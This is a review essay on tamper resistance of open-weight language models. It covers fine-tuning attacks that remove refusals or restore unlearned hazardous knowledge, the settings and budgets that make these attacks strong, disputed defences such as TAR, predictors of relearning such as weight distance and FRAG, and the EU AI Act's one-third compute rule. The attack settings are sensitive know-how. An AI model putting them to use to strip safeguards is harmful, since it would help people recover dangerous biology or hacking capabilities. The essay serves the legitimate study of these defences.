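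Chen and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate. Their experiment can't show this, because they ran all the optimizers at the same learning rate, and SGD normally needs a much higher one than Adam. With AdamW alone, changing the learning rate moved the result for RMU from 0.047 to 0.611, a range as wide as the one between optimizers. It is safer to conclude that neither setting describes an attack well without the other.

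The number of epochs has a similar problem. The RMU model reached 0.038 after one epoch on the forgotten facts alone, compared with 0.461 after one epoch on the forgotten and retained facts together. But the forgotten facts were a tenth of the combined data, so an epoch on them alone had about a tenth as many steps. The result also depends on the unlearned model. In the paper's main results, a different RMU model reached 0.420 after one epoch on the same forgotten facts.

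With enough training, the facts became extractable again under every method. After ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, extraction strength was 0.999 for RMU, 0.820 for NPO and 0.752 for FRP. The reference model had never been trained on the facts before, so its increase to 0.365 came entirely from new learning. Testers need such a reference to tell how much of an attack's success comes from recovering old knowledge. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are in a similar position to the reference model, so their safeguard can at best force an attacker to teach the material from scratch.

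### Searching for a strong attack

These results show that a tester can easily overrate a safeguard by accident, because it will survive an attack that uses an unsuitable learning rate. To avoid this, Hossain and colleagues searched for good attack settings in *TAMPERBENCH*. They attacked 21 open-weight models in nine ways. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the weights, and for each of these an optimisation program chose the settings for 40 trials per model. The learning rate could range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ and the length from 16 to 1,024 steps. The ninth attack leaves the weights unchanged, and they ran it with one fixed setting because a search would have taken too much compute.

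From each set of 40 trials, Hossain and colleagues selected the most harmful model that had lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For each of the 21 models, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74 on their scale from 0 to 1, which also reflects how detailed and convincing the answers are. Five of the models had special defences against tampering or harmful prompts, and the researchers used the versions that the defences' developers had released.

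A strong attack doesn't need much data. In a smaller experiment with 30 trials per model, they fine-tuned two larger models on only 64 harmful examples. Qwen3-32B reached a harmfulness of 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model, increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score from about 0.63 to about 0.7. (They used a different scoring program for that comparison, so its numbers are lower.)

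When an attacker searches for the best fine-tuning settings, the winning run is only a small part of the effort. If the program chose the six possible run lengths equally often, 40 trials would take about 13,300 steps, more than the 10,000 steps of O'Brien and colleagues, although no single run took more than 1,024. The worst result for each model is the highest from about 320 fine-tuning trials. An attacker who already knows which settings work can skip all the failed trials, so it is fair to count the search in the budget of the first attack but not of later ones.

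The search program optimised for harmfulness without considering MMLU-Pro, and Hossain and colleagues applied the 10% limit only afterwards. The program may therefore have spent many trials on settings that ruin the model. A search that applied the limit from the start might have found stronger attacks.

They also show that a paper could honestly report a defence as a success by testing it only against a weak attack. Several defences were designed for less powerful attackers, so the researchers tried an attack with at most 64 steps in which only 2% of the data was harmful. At 16 examples per step, that is at most about 20 harmful examples. Tuning one defence, Booster, against this attack reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of the two defences in this experiment ended with harmfulness of 0.82 or higher.

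This may explain part of the gap between developers' claims and outside tests that Casper and colleagues found in their review, mentioned in the first section. Developers can tune a defence, even unintentionally, to the attack they test it against. Outside testers use different learning rates, data and software, and have no stake in the defence surviving.

The budgets in these tests differ in almost every respect:

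| Test | Longest run | Learning rate | Data for the attack | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | about 10,000 steps | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 24,453 specialist documents, used twice | 4 per model, averaged |
| Hossain and colleagues, full attacks | 1,024 steps | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ | 1,350 examples | 40 per model and attack, worst result reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, weakened attack | 64 steps | chosen by search | 2% harmful examples | 40 to find the strongest version |
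| Chen and colleagues, main tests | 1 epoch | 10⁻⁵ | forgotten facts, retained facts or both | 1 for each choice of data |
| Chen and colleagues, longer runs | 10 epochs | 10⁻⁵ | forgotten and retained facts | 1 for each length |

The tested models also differ in what they know. Hossain and colleagues looked at models that know how to answer a harmful request but refuse, while the filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues lack some of the knowledge. Teaching a model a new subject usually takes more training than removing a refusal, which can take very little. The difference between several hundred and 10,000 steps therefore reflects the task as well as the quality of the safeguard.

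### Limiting the damage to the model

Without a limit on how much ability a model can lose, a search for harmful models can end with useless ones. When Hossain and colleagues removed that limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B produced by training all the weights scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Guessing would score about 10%, since each question has ten options.

Like the pixel rule for images, the limit defines which attacks count, but it depends on what the model can still do after the attack, not on how far the weights have moved. Researchers choose its level, and raising it from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness, especially for two small Qwen models.

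MMLU-Pro is a reasonable stand-in for some other abilities. When its score fell by at least 10%, so did scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and programming in 79% to 89% of cases. But MMLU-Pro scores did not correlate with scores on LAB-Bench, a test of skills for biological research. An attack could therefore stay within the limit and still destroy the ability someone would need for a biological weapon, or exceed the limit and leave that ability intact.

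The limit also works badly for models that are already weak. On the 560 questions Hossain and colleagues used, a loss of 10% means about 25 fewer correct answers for a model that starts at 45%, but about 10 for one that starts at 18%, which is close to the random error in a single score. Two of the defences they tried, CTRL and T-Vaccine, brought Llama models down to between 7% and 9%, slightly worse than guessing, so it is mostly luck whether an attack on such a model stays within the limit.

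A model can also seem resistant to tampering because it is less capable. After malicious attacks, the smallest Qwen3 base model, with 0.6 billion weights, had an average harmfulness of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the 8-billion-weight version. The two refused at similar rates, 12% and 10%, but the small model mostly gave vaguer and less convincing answers.

### The dispute over TAR

TAR, a defence by Tamirisa and colleagues, shows how hard it can be to agree on whether a safeguard works. It simulates hostile fine-tuning during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Qi and colleagues re-examined claims that safeguards are durable in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), which Hossain and colleagues cite as evidence that unreliable tests have led to conclusions that others later overturned. O'Brien and colleagues report that two outside groups,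 including Qi's, found that TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning, made the model's writing less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities. O'Brien's group left TAR out of its own comparison for these reasons and because TAR needs a lot of computation and careful handling.

Hossain and colleagues found some resistance in the TAR model that Tamirisa and colleagues released. Its worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the score of the same Llama model without a defence. After malicious attacks, it refused 38% of harmful requests on average, compared with 10% for the undefended model. Of the five released models with defences, only TAR had a clearly higher refusal rate.

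Even before any attack, however, the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of the gap arose because the model did not give the letter of an answer, as instructed, in 22% of its responses. When another language model graded the answers by their content, the score rose only to 24%. Tamirisa and colleagues had themselves reported a drop from 67.3% to 54.7% on MMLU, an easier test.

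The refusals suggest that some of the resistance is real, since a model that had only lost ability would try to answer and do badly. It is hard to say how much is real, because Hossain and colleagues discarded the result of any attack that made the TAR model lose more than about 10 correct answers. That limit may have excluded attacks that would have counted against a stronger model.

They also applied TAR to three models themselves, using the default settings from the original paper. Average harmfulness after malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not improve on the other two. With another group's implementation of TAR and better settings, harmfulness on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 0.39 to 0.22 under the weakened 64-step attack, but the full LoRA attack still succeeded. Whether TAR works therefore depends on the copy of the model, the software, the original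 model and the attacker's budget. A single number of steps can't summarise all of this, so a developer and an outside tester could disagree even if both report their results correctly.

### Can FLOP provide a common scale?

Security engineers have long measured protection by its work factor, the amount of computation needed to break it. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) propose doing the same for language models in *Risk Under Pressure*, with FLOP as the unit. They studied jailbreak prompts, where researchers usually report the success rate after a fixed number of attempts, even though some attempts can take far more compute than others. For one model with 8 billion weights, the compute needed to succeed on half of the harmful requests ranged from 26 trillion to 504 trillion FLOP per request, depending on the type of attack.

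Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that FLOP counts don't depend on the hardware or on how efficiently someone uses it, and that anyone can convert them into time, energy or money for a particular machine. They also allow for attacks that combine different kinds of work, such as running the target model, calculating gradients and asking a second model to improve a prompt.

Tampering can also be measured in FLOP. Training all the weights takes about $6ND$ FLOP. LoRA takes roughly $4ND$ because it doesn't calculate gradients for the frozen weights, so a LoRA run with the same number of steps and examples uses about a third less compute. A FLOP count can also include the failed trials of a search and attacks that change no weights. Neither a count of training steps nor a weight distance can compare these with other tampering.

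Whether fine-tuning takes less compute than prompt attacks depends on how many requests the attacker makes. Suppose an attacker fine-tunes an 8-billion-weight model for 100 steps, each on 16 examples of 500 tokens. This takes 3.8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, as much as about 76 of the most compute-intensive prompt attacks above. The attacker fine-tunes only once but has to run a prompt attack for every new request, so fine-tuning takes less total compute after about 76 requests. Against the least compute-intensive prompt attack, that point comes after about 1,500 requests.

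FLOP misses large parts of an attacker's total effort. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, SGD and Adagrad used almost the same compute, but only one of them recovered anything. FLOP doesn't measure the skill needed to choose good settings, although the compute used to search for them can partly stand in for it. It also leaves out the effort of obtaining data. Training on a token from Wikipedia takes exactly as many FLOP as training on a token from the specialist biology collection, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be the hardest part of the attack to obtain.

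## Does weight distance predict how easily a change can be undone?

If unlearned models whose weights had moved further always took a larger fine-tuning budget to restore, a developer could predict resistance to relearning from weight distance alone, without running an attack. Siddiqui and colleagues found a relation of this kind in image classifiers, but Chen and colleagues argue that it is unreliable in language models. Both groups mostly ran the same attack on every model and compared how much each recovered, so their results show recovery at a fixed budget, not the budget needed for full recovery.

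### Forgotten photographs come back

Siddiqui and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a classifier with about 11 million weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. They then used ten existing methods to make it forget 500 of the photographs. For comparison, they trained another model from scratch without those 500. They chose small classifiers partly because large language models are too expensive to retrain for such a test.

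A classifier can recognise an ordinary aeroplane it has never seen, so the retrained model was almost perfect on typical photographs, and forgetting them made no measurable difference. The main experiments therefore used unusual pictures of aeroplanes, on which the retrained model scored just under 50%.

The attack fine-tuned each model for 10 epochs on the 49,500 photographs it was supposed to remember. Although this data included none of the forgotten photographs, accuracy on them rose from around 50% to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods. The retrained model stayed at about 50% under the same attack. The recovered accuracy must therefore have come from traces of the original training that unlearning left in the weights.

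Fine-tuning on new photographs of the same kind also restored some accuracy, but less than fine-tuning on the original training photographs. An attacker without the training data may therefore need a larger fine-tuning budget.

### Distances and barriers

The methods that failed worst, including circuit breaking and random relabelling, moved the weights only a little. Two methods that penalise large weights moved them further, and their changes were harder to undo. Siddiqui and colleagues plot this relation but give no correlation coefficient, and they compare only about a dozen methods.

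They also looked at linear mode connectivity, which describes the models on the straight line between two sets of weights:

$$w(\lambda) = (1-\lambda)\,w_0 + \lambda\,w', \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1 .$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$, for example, every weight is the average of its two values. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) defines the error barrier as the highest error along this line minus the average of the errors at its two ends. If the errors are 5% and 7% at the ends and peak at 40% between them, the barrier is 34 percentage points. Two models are linearly mode connected if the barrier is approximately zero, and the paper allows up to 2 points for noise.

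Siddiqui and colleagues found a high barrier between the original classifier and the retrained one. They also found barriers between the original and the models produced by the more resistant unlearning methods, but none for SCRUB, one of the methods that failed. One interpretation is that a model without a barrier is still in the same low-loss region as the original, so a little training can return it to the old solution.

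However, weight distance and barriers can't directly cause resistance to relearning. They can only be signs of something else that unlearning did to the model. Reordering the hidden units of a poorly unlearned model, as described earlier, would move its weights far from the original and could create a high barrier. But the reordered model would relearn exactly as fast as before, because gradient descent and Adam would give every weight the same updates in its new position.

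### Pushing the weights away

If distance goes with resistance, a developer might try to increase it deliberately. Siddiqui and colleagues tested three ways of doing so:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on the retained photographs.
- Weight Dist Reg rewards distance from the original weights during training while keeping the error on the retained photographs low.
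- CBFT creates a barrier by increasing the loss of the model halfway between the original and the current weights.

The first two gave the best resistance on CIFAR-10. CBFT resisted less well, although it produced the highest barrier, and its distance was fairly small. The researchers therefore consider L2 distance a more reliable predictor than barrier height. But CBFT resisted strongly on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, so this ranking may not always hold.

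Weight Distortion adds noise of 0.02 to 11 million weights, which by a rough calculation moves the model an L2 distance of about 66. If the attack used Adam and batches of 128 photographs, as the original training did, it would take about 3,900 steps at a learning rate of at most 10⁻⁵. A random walk of that length would cover only about 2. The attack would therefore be very unlikely to return the model to its original weights, and could succeed only if a solution that included the forgotten photographs lay close to the new weights.

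The most resistant models also had the lowest accuracy on test photographs. With the same settings, Weight Dist Reg lost its resistance on ResNet-34, which has about twice as many weights. Siddiqui and colleagues suspect that the larger model needed different settings. A developer who relied on the method without running an attack would have missed the failure.

### Equal distances in language models

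Chen and colleagues found pairs of language models whose weights had moved equally far but which relearned very differently. The clearest case is a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights that had learned facts about invented people. NPO and RMU, two of the unlearning methods from the previous section, moved its weights by almost the same distance. The table gives averages over three experiments, in which the model had to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the facts. Higher extraction strength means the model can complete more of a forgotten answer word for word.

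| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| L2 distance from the original | 1.51 | 1.49 |
| Extraction strength before the attack | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| After one epoch on retained facts | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| After one epoch on forgotten and retained facts | 0.28 | 0.76 |

The stronger attack raised extraction strength by 0.20 for NPO and 0.70 for RMU. The two models started at similar levels, which matters because *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) points out that such increases can mislead when starting levels differ. Someone who knew only the weight distances would have expected the two models to resist about equally well.

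A model can also look resistant because it no longer works. In a 1-billion-weight model, Chen and colleagues set the largest 3% of the weights in certain layers to zero. This moved the model by a distance of 236, about twice as far as their own method, FRP. Extraction strength was 0.033 both before and after an attack on retained facts, which looks like excellent resistance, but the model's usefulness score had fallen from about 0.6 to zero. Random noise broke other copies in the same way, and ranking by L2 distance placed these above the models that had actually unlearned something.

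Noise can also mislead in the opposite way. The researchers added it to many of the weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and tested the model's knowledge of hacking with multiple-choice questions. The higher noise level moved the weights by 404, nearly as far as FRP did. Accuracy was 56% before the attack and 54% afterwards, so the attack recovered nothing. But the original model had scored 58%, so the noise had removed almost no knowledge for the attack to recover.

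Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, found both patterns in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. They attacked 11 unlearned versions and measured how much accuracy the attack recovered on questions about dangerous biology and hacking. Three methods had hardly changed the model, and the attack recovered almost nothing. Three others had wrecked the model, and the attack recovered at most 1.2 percentage points. The other five had suppressed the knowledge while leaving the model usable, and the attack recovered between 6 and 30 points.

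Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the model's sensitivity to the text it was meant to forget, which is different from weight distance. For each weight, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss over the text and compared the averages before and after unlearning. Larger changes went with more recovery, with a rank correlation of 0.65. Siddiqui and colleagues' result for distance would suggest the opposite, but much of this correlation probably reflects the three methods that changed almost nothing and so left nothing to recover. Any predictor of resistance therefore needs to be used alongside checks that the model really lost the material and still works.

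### Scoring where the change falls

Chen and colleagues propose replacing distance with a score called the Forget-Retain Alignment Gap (FRAG). It measures whether unlearning changed the weights that matter most for the forgotten text and left alone those that matter for everything else.

A layer multiplies input $j$ by the weight $W_{ij}$ and adds the result to output $i$. Let $x_j^f$ be the typical size of that input on the forgotten text, and $x_j^r$ its typical size on the retained text. The importance of the weight for each kind of text is then

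$$F_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^f}{x_j^r}, \qquad R_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\,\frac{x_j^r}{x_j^f} .$$

(A tiny constant in each denominator prevents division by zero.) With $D_{ij} = (W'_{ij} - W_{ij})^2$ for the squared change in each weight, the score is

$$\text{FRAG} = \cos(F, D) - \cos(R, D) .$$

As an example, take two weights of size 1. The first input has size 2 on forgotten text and 1 on retained text, and the second has these sizes the other way round. This gives $F = (2, 0.5)$ and $R = (0.5, 2)$. Three changes with the same L2 distance then get very different scores:

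| Change to the two weights | L2 distance | cos(F, D) | cos(R, D) | FRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.97 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| (0.71, 0.71) | 1 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | 0.97 | −0.73 |

Random noise resembles the second row because it changes both kinds of weight equally. Without the subtraction, it could score highly. In the 14-billion-weight model, its cosine with the weights important for forgotten text was about 0.38, compared with 0.22 for FRP. After the subtraction, FRP scored 0.092 and the noise scored 0.004.

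The reason to expect such a score to work lies in how a layer learns. The gradient for a weight is the gradient for its output multiplied by its input:

$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial y_i}\, x_j .$$

Fine-tuning can't reverse an edit to a weight if the weight's input is zero on all the attacker's text, because its gradient is then zero. For example, suppose unlearning sets a weight to zero, and the weight's input is active only on text about one invented author. An attacker who trains only on text about other authors will leave the weight at zero. If the attacker also has text about the invented author, the input becomes active and fine-tuning can restore the weight.

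This argument is weaker when the input is small but not zero. Plain gradient descent would then hardly move the weight, but AdamW, which Chen and colleagues used in their main attacks, can still move it by a full learning rate. The researchers also note that nearly every weight plays some part in both kinds of text. The zero-gradient argument therefore no longer guarantees that an edit will survive, though it still could, because updates computed from other text needn't push the weight back towards its old value.

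### How well does FRAG predict recovery?

Chen and colleagues compared the two predictors on 30 working models, made with five unlearning methods, three amounts of forgotten data and two sizes of Llama. The attack trained the models on both forgotten and retained facts. The table shows rank correlations between each predictor and the increase in extraction strength. A correlation of −1 would mean that a higher score always went with less recovery, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. The researchers also calculated the correlations without FRP because they had designed it on the same principle as FRAG.

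| Models | L2 distance | FRAG | L2 distance, without FRP | FRAG, without FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −0.56 | −0.92 | −0.36 | −0.85 |
| 3 billion weights | −0.17 | −0.72 | +0.13 | −0.71 |
| All | −0.36 | −0.78 | −0.10 | −0.74 |

By these figures, FRAG is a much better predictor than distance, but that advantage is uncertain because the scores the paper lists for individual models don't reproduce the correlation it reports for FRAG. For the 24 models without FRP, the listed scores give a correlation of −0.10 for L2 distance, as reported, but only about −0.30 for FRAG. Rounding gives several models the same FRAG score, but it can't explain the difference, because breaking every tie in FRAG's favour still gives only −0.38. The researchers may have calculated the correlations from a different version of the scores.

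The correlations also combine two very different groups. Two of the five methods, FRP and the older Selective Pruning, set a small share of the weights to zero and moved the models by more than 100. The other three, including NPO and RMU, fine-tuned the models and moved them by about 3 at most. FRAG separates the groups clearly, and the pruned models tended to resist better.

Among the 18 fine-tuned models, the rank correlation with recovery, calculated from the listed values, is about +0.1 for FRAG and +0.4 for L2 distance. FRAG therefore hardly predicted recovery within this group, and models with a larger L2 distance tended to recover more. One likely reason is that forgetting more facts moved the weights further and also left more to recover. In the 3-billion-weight example, NPO resisted recovery far better than RMU but had a lower FRAG score, 0.00002 compared with 0.00007. Chen and colleagues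 acknowledge that FRAG separates pruning from fine-tuning much better than it ranks fine-tuned models.

Their best evidence against distance as a predictor comes from comparing the two pruning methods in a 1-billion-weight model. Selective Pruning moved the model by 120, and the attack then raised extraction strength by 0.144. FRP moved it by 123, and the increase was only 0.049. FRP also left the model less useful, with a score of 0.37 compared with 0.50, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the choice of weights. At distances of 86 to 89, the usefulness scores were closer, at 0.54 and 0.48, and the increase in extraction strength was still more than twice as large for Selective Pruning.

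If FRAG proves reliable, it will save a lot of time. Calculating it took 25 seconds for the 1-billion-weight model, while the shortest attack took about 30 minutes.

### Can both papers be right?

Siddiqui and colleagues removed individual photographs from classifiers with 11 to 21 million weights, while Chen and colleagues removed facts or a whole area of knowledge from language models with 1 to 14 billion weights. Even a change of dataset can reverse a result. *UNO* (2025) applied several unlearning methods to image generators and attacked each unlearned model for 50 steps. With handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced less of the forgotten material than a retrained model did after the same attack, but with photographs of faces, every one produced more.

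Barriers also behaved differently in the two settings. Chen and colleagues measured the barrier for 42 language models that had been through fine-tuning or FRP. It was zero for all of them, including those that relearned almost everything, so it can't be used to rank the models by how much they relearned. The difference between the settings may arise because the image classifier was retrained from random weights, whereas the language models had changed only slightly since their original training.

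Some of Chen and colleagues' results fit the idea that changes that move the weights further are harder to undo. In the 1-billion-weight experiment with the largest set of forgotten facts, their reference model, which had never learned those facts, was at a distance of 3.3 from the original. The fine-tuned unlearned models all moved 1.3 or less, and far more of the facts could be recovered from them than from the reference model. But Selective Pruning moved the model by 120, and more could still be recovered from it than from the reference model, so distance is a poor guide when the methods change the weights in such different ways.

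Their noise tests also don't show whether Weight Distortion would work in a language model. Weight Distortion adds noise and then repairs the model on retained data, but the noisy language models were attacked without being repaired first. The repair may be essential, because it rebuilds the wanted abilities and not the unwanted ones.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this idea in language models with about 100 million weights. One model had learned English and Korean, and another only English. They trained the bilingual model to reproduce the English-only model's outputs almost exactly, on both languages. Then they fine-tuned it on Korean for up to 500 steps, at several learning rates. It relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model did. But when a model that started from random weights was trained to imitate the English-only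 model, it relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did.

A new model is expensive to train, so Lee and colleagues developed a method that damages the unlearned model only partly:

$$w_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta\,\text{noise} .$$

They then trained the damaged model to imitate the unlearned one. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the damage alone moves the weights by at least about half their norm, much further than the first section's estimates for ordinary instruction tuning. More damage made the model more resistant but took more compute to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched the resistance of a model trained only on filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the compute.

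This is the best evidence that large movements can help language models forget. It doesn't show that distance is the cause, because the repair budget increased along with the damage. Just shrinking the weights before the repair also worked, so adding noise isn't essential. A useful next experiment would be to apply damage and repair at several strengths to the models Chen and colleagues used, and compare how well L2 distance and FRAG predict the result.

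### Training for slow relearning

Developers could instead measure an attacker's progress directly and try to slow it down. Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, fine-tune an unlearned model on the forgotten data and add up its remaining error at every step:

$$\text{delay} = \sum_{t=0}^{K} \big(\text{error after } t \text{ steps} - \text{lowest possible error}\big) .$$

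Suppose that two unlearned models both start with an excess error of 1, and we add up each model's excess over all the steps of relearning. If each step halves the first model's excess, the sum is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, which approaches 2. If each step removes a tenth of the second model's remaining excess, the sum approaches 10. The models would score the same on a test before the attack, but the second takes much longer to relearn. However, a model that starts with a very high error can also have a large sum, even if it relearns quickly.

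For plain gradient descent with a suitable step size, and a loss with a single valley, Tran and Woo prove that the delay is at most

$$\kappa \times \text{excess loss at the start} .$$

Here $\kappa$, the condition number, is the curvature of the loss in its steepest direction divided by the curvature in its flattest. When $\kappa$ is high, a step small enough to avoid overshooting in the steep direction makes little progress along the flat one. The two example models would reach the bound exactly if their condition numbers were 2 and 10.

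Their training method is designed to increase the two quantities in the bound rather than calculate the delay itself, which would require simulating an attack at every step, much as TAR does. Each update raises the loss on the forgotten data, lowers the loss on the retained data, and mixes a little random noise into the weights. The noise is supposed to make the condition number more like that of an untrained network. It also pushes the weights away from the original, similar to Weight Distortion.

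In image classifiers, the method produced long delays under gradient descent and accuracy close to that of a retrained model. It did not lengthen the delay in Stable Diffusion, an image generator that the researchers trained to stop producing nude images. They added their two components to two existing unlearning methods and attacked the models with Adam, because plain gradient descent doesn't work well enough for this generator. With the components added, the models produced fewer nude images before the attack but relearned slightly faster. The delay fell from 538 to 517 with one method and from 530 to 507 with the other.

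Tran and Woo attribute this to how Adam works. Their bound covers only gradient descent, and Adam's separate step size for each parameter can remove part of the difficulty a high condition number creates. Most attacks on language models use Adam, so a developer who wants to slow them down would have to measure the delay with Adam as well, at the learning rates an attacker is likely to choose.

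## What do laws count when someone modifies a model?

The rules for large AI models in the EU, California and New York measure training compute, and none mentions weight distance. One practical reason is that a company can estimate compute before training but can measure weight distance only afterward.

These laws also have a different purpose from tamper-resistance tests. They determine who must document a model, assess its risks and answer to a regulator. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model to get help with a weapon, and never offers the modified model to anyone else, doesn't become a provider under EU law, however much compute the fine-tuning takes.

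### The EU's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A provider is whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify when whoever did the fine-tuning becomes a provider. The European Commission addressed this in its guidelines of July 2025. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

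For a downstream modifier (a party other than the original provider), the test is the one from the first section: a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale risk from the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model is advanced enough if its total training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The indicative criterion is

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}} .$$

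The word "indicative" suggests that a modification that uses little compute could still make someone a provider if its effects were large enough. But the European Commission's published answers to common questions describe the rule more rigidly, as applying when a modification uses more than a third of the original compute. A company that uses little compute to change a model greatly can't be sure which version would apply.

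The Commission chose a relative threshold so that it would treat models equally regardless of size, since training a larger model on the same data takes more compute. With the $6ND$ rule, the number of weights cancels out:

$$\frac{6ND_{\text{modification}}}{6ND_{\text{original}}} = \frac{D_{\text{modification}}}{D_{\text{original}}} .$$

Under the one-third rule, a modifier who trains all the weights of a dense language model therefore crosses the threshold after processing a third as many tokens as the original developer did. With LoRA, which takes roughly $4ND$ of compute, the modifier crosses it after processing about half as many tokens as the developer did.

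The rule treats models equally only if their developers trained them on equal amounts of data. In the guidelines' annex, one model has 600 million weights and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, and another has 2.5 billion weights and was trained on 12 trillion. The threshold, a third of the original data, is 12 trillion tokens for the smaller model but only 4 trillion for the larger one. Fine-tuning on 5 trillion tokens would cross the threshold for the larger model but stay far below it for the smaller one.

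Modifiers often don't know the original compute. If they can't estimate it either, the Commission replaces the threshold with a fixed one:

| Original model | Substitute threshold |
|---|---|
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Any other general-purpose model | a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

The figure of 10²³ FLOP comes from the Commission's criterion for a general-purpose model, which also requires that the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The substitutes can be much stricter than the normal rule. If a model took 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, a third of that is about 6.7 × 10²⁵, which is 20 times the substitute. A modifier therefore has good reason to find out how much compute the original training used.

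### Which operations count

The Commission accepts two ways of estimating compute. One is to count operations from the model's design, as with $6ND$. The other is to multiply the number of processors by their running time in seconds, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. One model in the annex, with a billion weights, took 370,000 processor-hours on hardware with a peak of 989 trillion operations per second. At 50% utilisation, that is about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A modifier with the same hardware and efficiency would reach a third of this after about 123,000 processor-hours, which would cost roughly $370,000 at the $3 per hour assumed earlier.

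For a model without systemic risk, the guidelines count only compute that contributes directly to updating the weights. For one with systemic risk, they count everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions:

| Included for models with systemic risk | Excluded |
|---|---|
| Training and fine-tuning | Testing the finished model |
| Generating private synthetic training data, even the part that the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
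| Training any existing weights that the developer merges into the model | Training a reward model, or the teacher model in distillation |
| | Experiments that helped only through what people learned from them |

If a developer generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 examples counts. A search for good fine-tuning settings, such as the 40 trials that Hossain and colleagues ran for each attack, would probably count as an experiment, so the total would include only the winning run.

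Merging models by averaging their weights takes almost no compute. Adding the compute used to produce the weights being merged gives a more realistic figure, but the guidelines don't explain how much of it belongs to the modification when someone merges two models made by other people. Quantization and pruning add almost no compute, however the guidelines are read.

Estimates may be off by up to 30%, provided that the company documents its method and assumptions. This tolerance matters more for a ratio than for a single figure, because both numbers in the ratio can be wrong. If the compute estimates for the modification and the original training are each off by up to 30%, a reported share anywhere from about 18% to 62% could have a true value on either side of one third. A company near the one-third threshold could therefore conclude in good faith that it is above or below it.

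### What a new provider has to do

For a model without systemic risk, the modifier's duties cover only the modification. The Commission expects the modifier to provide technical documentation of the changes, a copyright policy, and a public summary of the new training data. A company outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Free and open-source releases are exempt from the documentation and representative requirements, but they still need the copyright policy and the data summary.

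The consequences are much greater if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model has it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks. The modifier must also evaluate the whole model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

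The one-third rule doesn't apply to original providers that fine-tune their own models. The Commission regards everything they do to a model after its main training run starts, including changes after release, as part of the same model's life. The original provider could add 50% more compute without creating a new model, while another company that did the same would become a provider itself.

This makes sense because the original provider already has duties throughout the model's lifetime. It must keep the documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. It must also track the model's total compute, since further training can push it over 10²⁵ FLOP. A downstream modifier has no such duties until the law treats it as a provider, so the law needs a threshold for when that happens.

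Because of this difference in treatment, authorities have to decide who made the change. That isn't obvious when a customer fine-tunes a model through the original provider's online service. The Commission decides such cases individually and considers control over the weights an important factor.

### How the rule changed after consultation

The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed a different rule in April 2025. (The AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.)

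| | Consultation draft, April 2025 | Final guidelines, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute that suggests a general-purpose model | 10²² FLOP | 10²³ FLOP |
| Threshold for modifying such a model | fixed, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | a third of the original compute |
| Threshold for modifying a model with systemic risk | fixed, about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | a third of the original compute |
| The original provider's own changes | a new model above the same fixed thresholds | always the same model |

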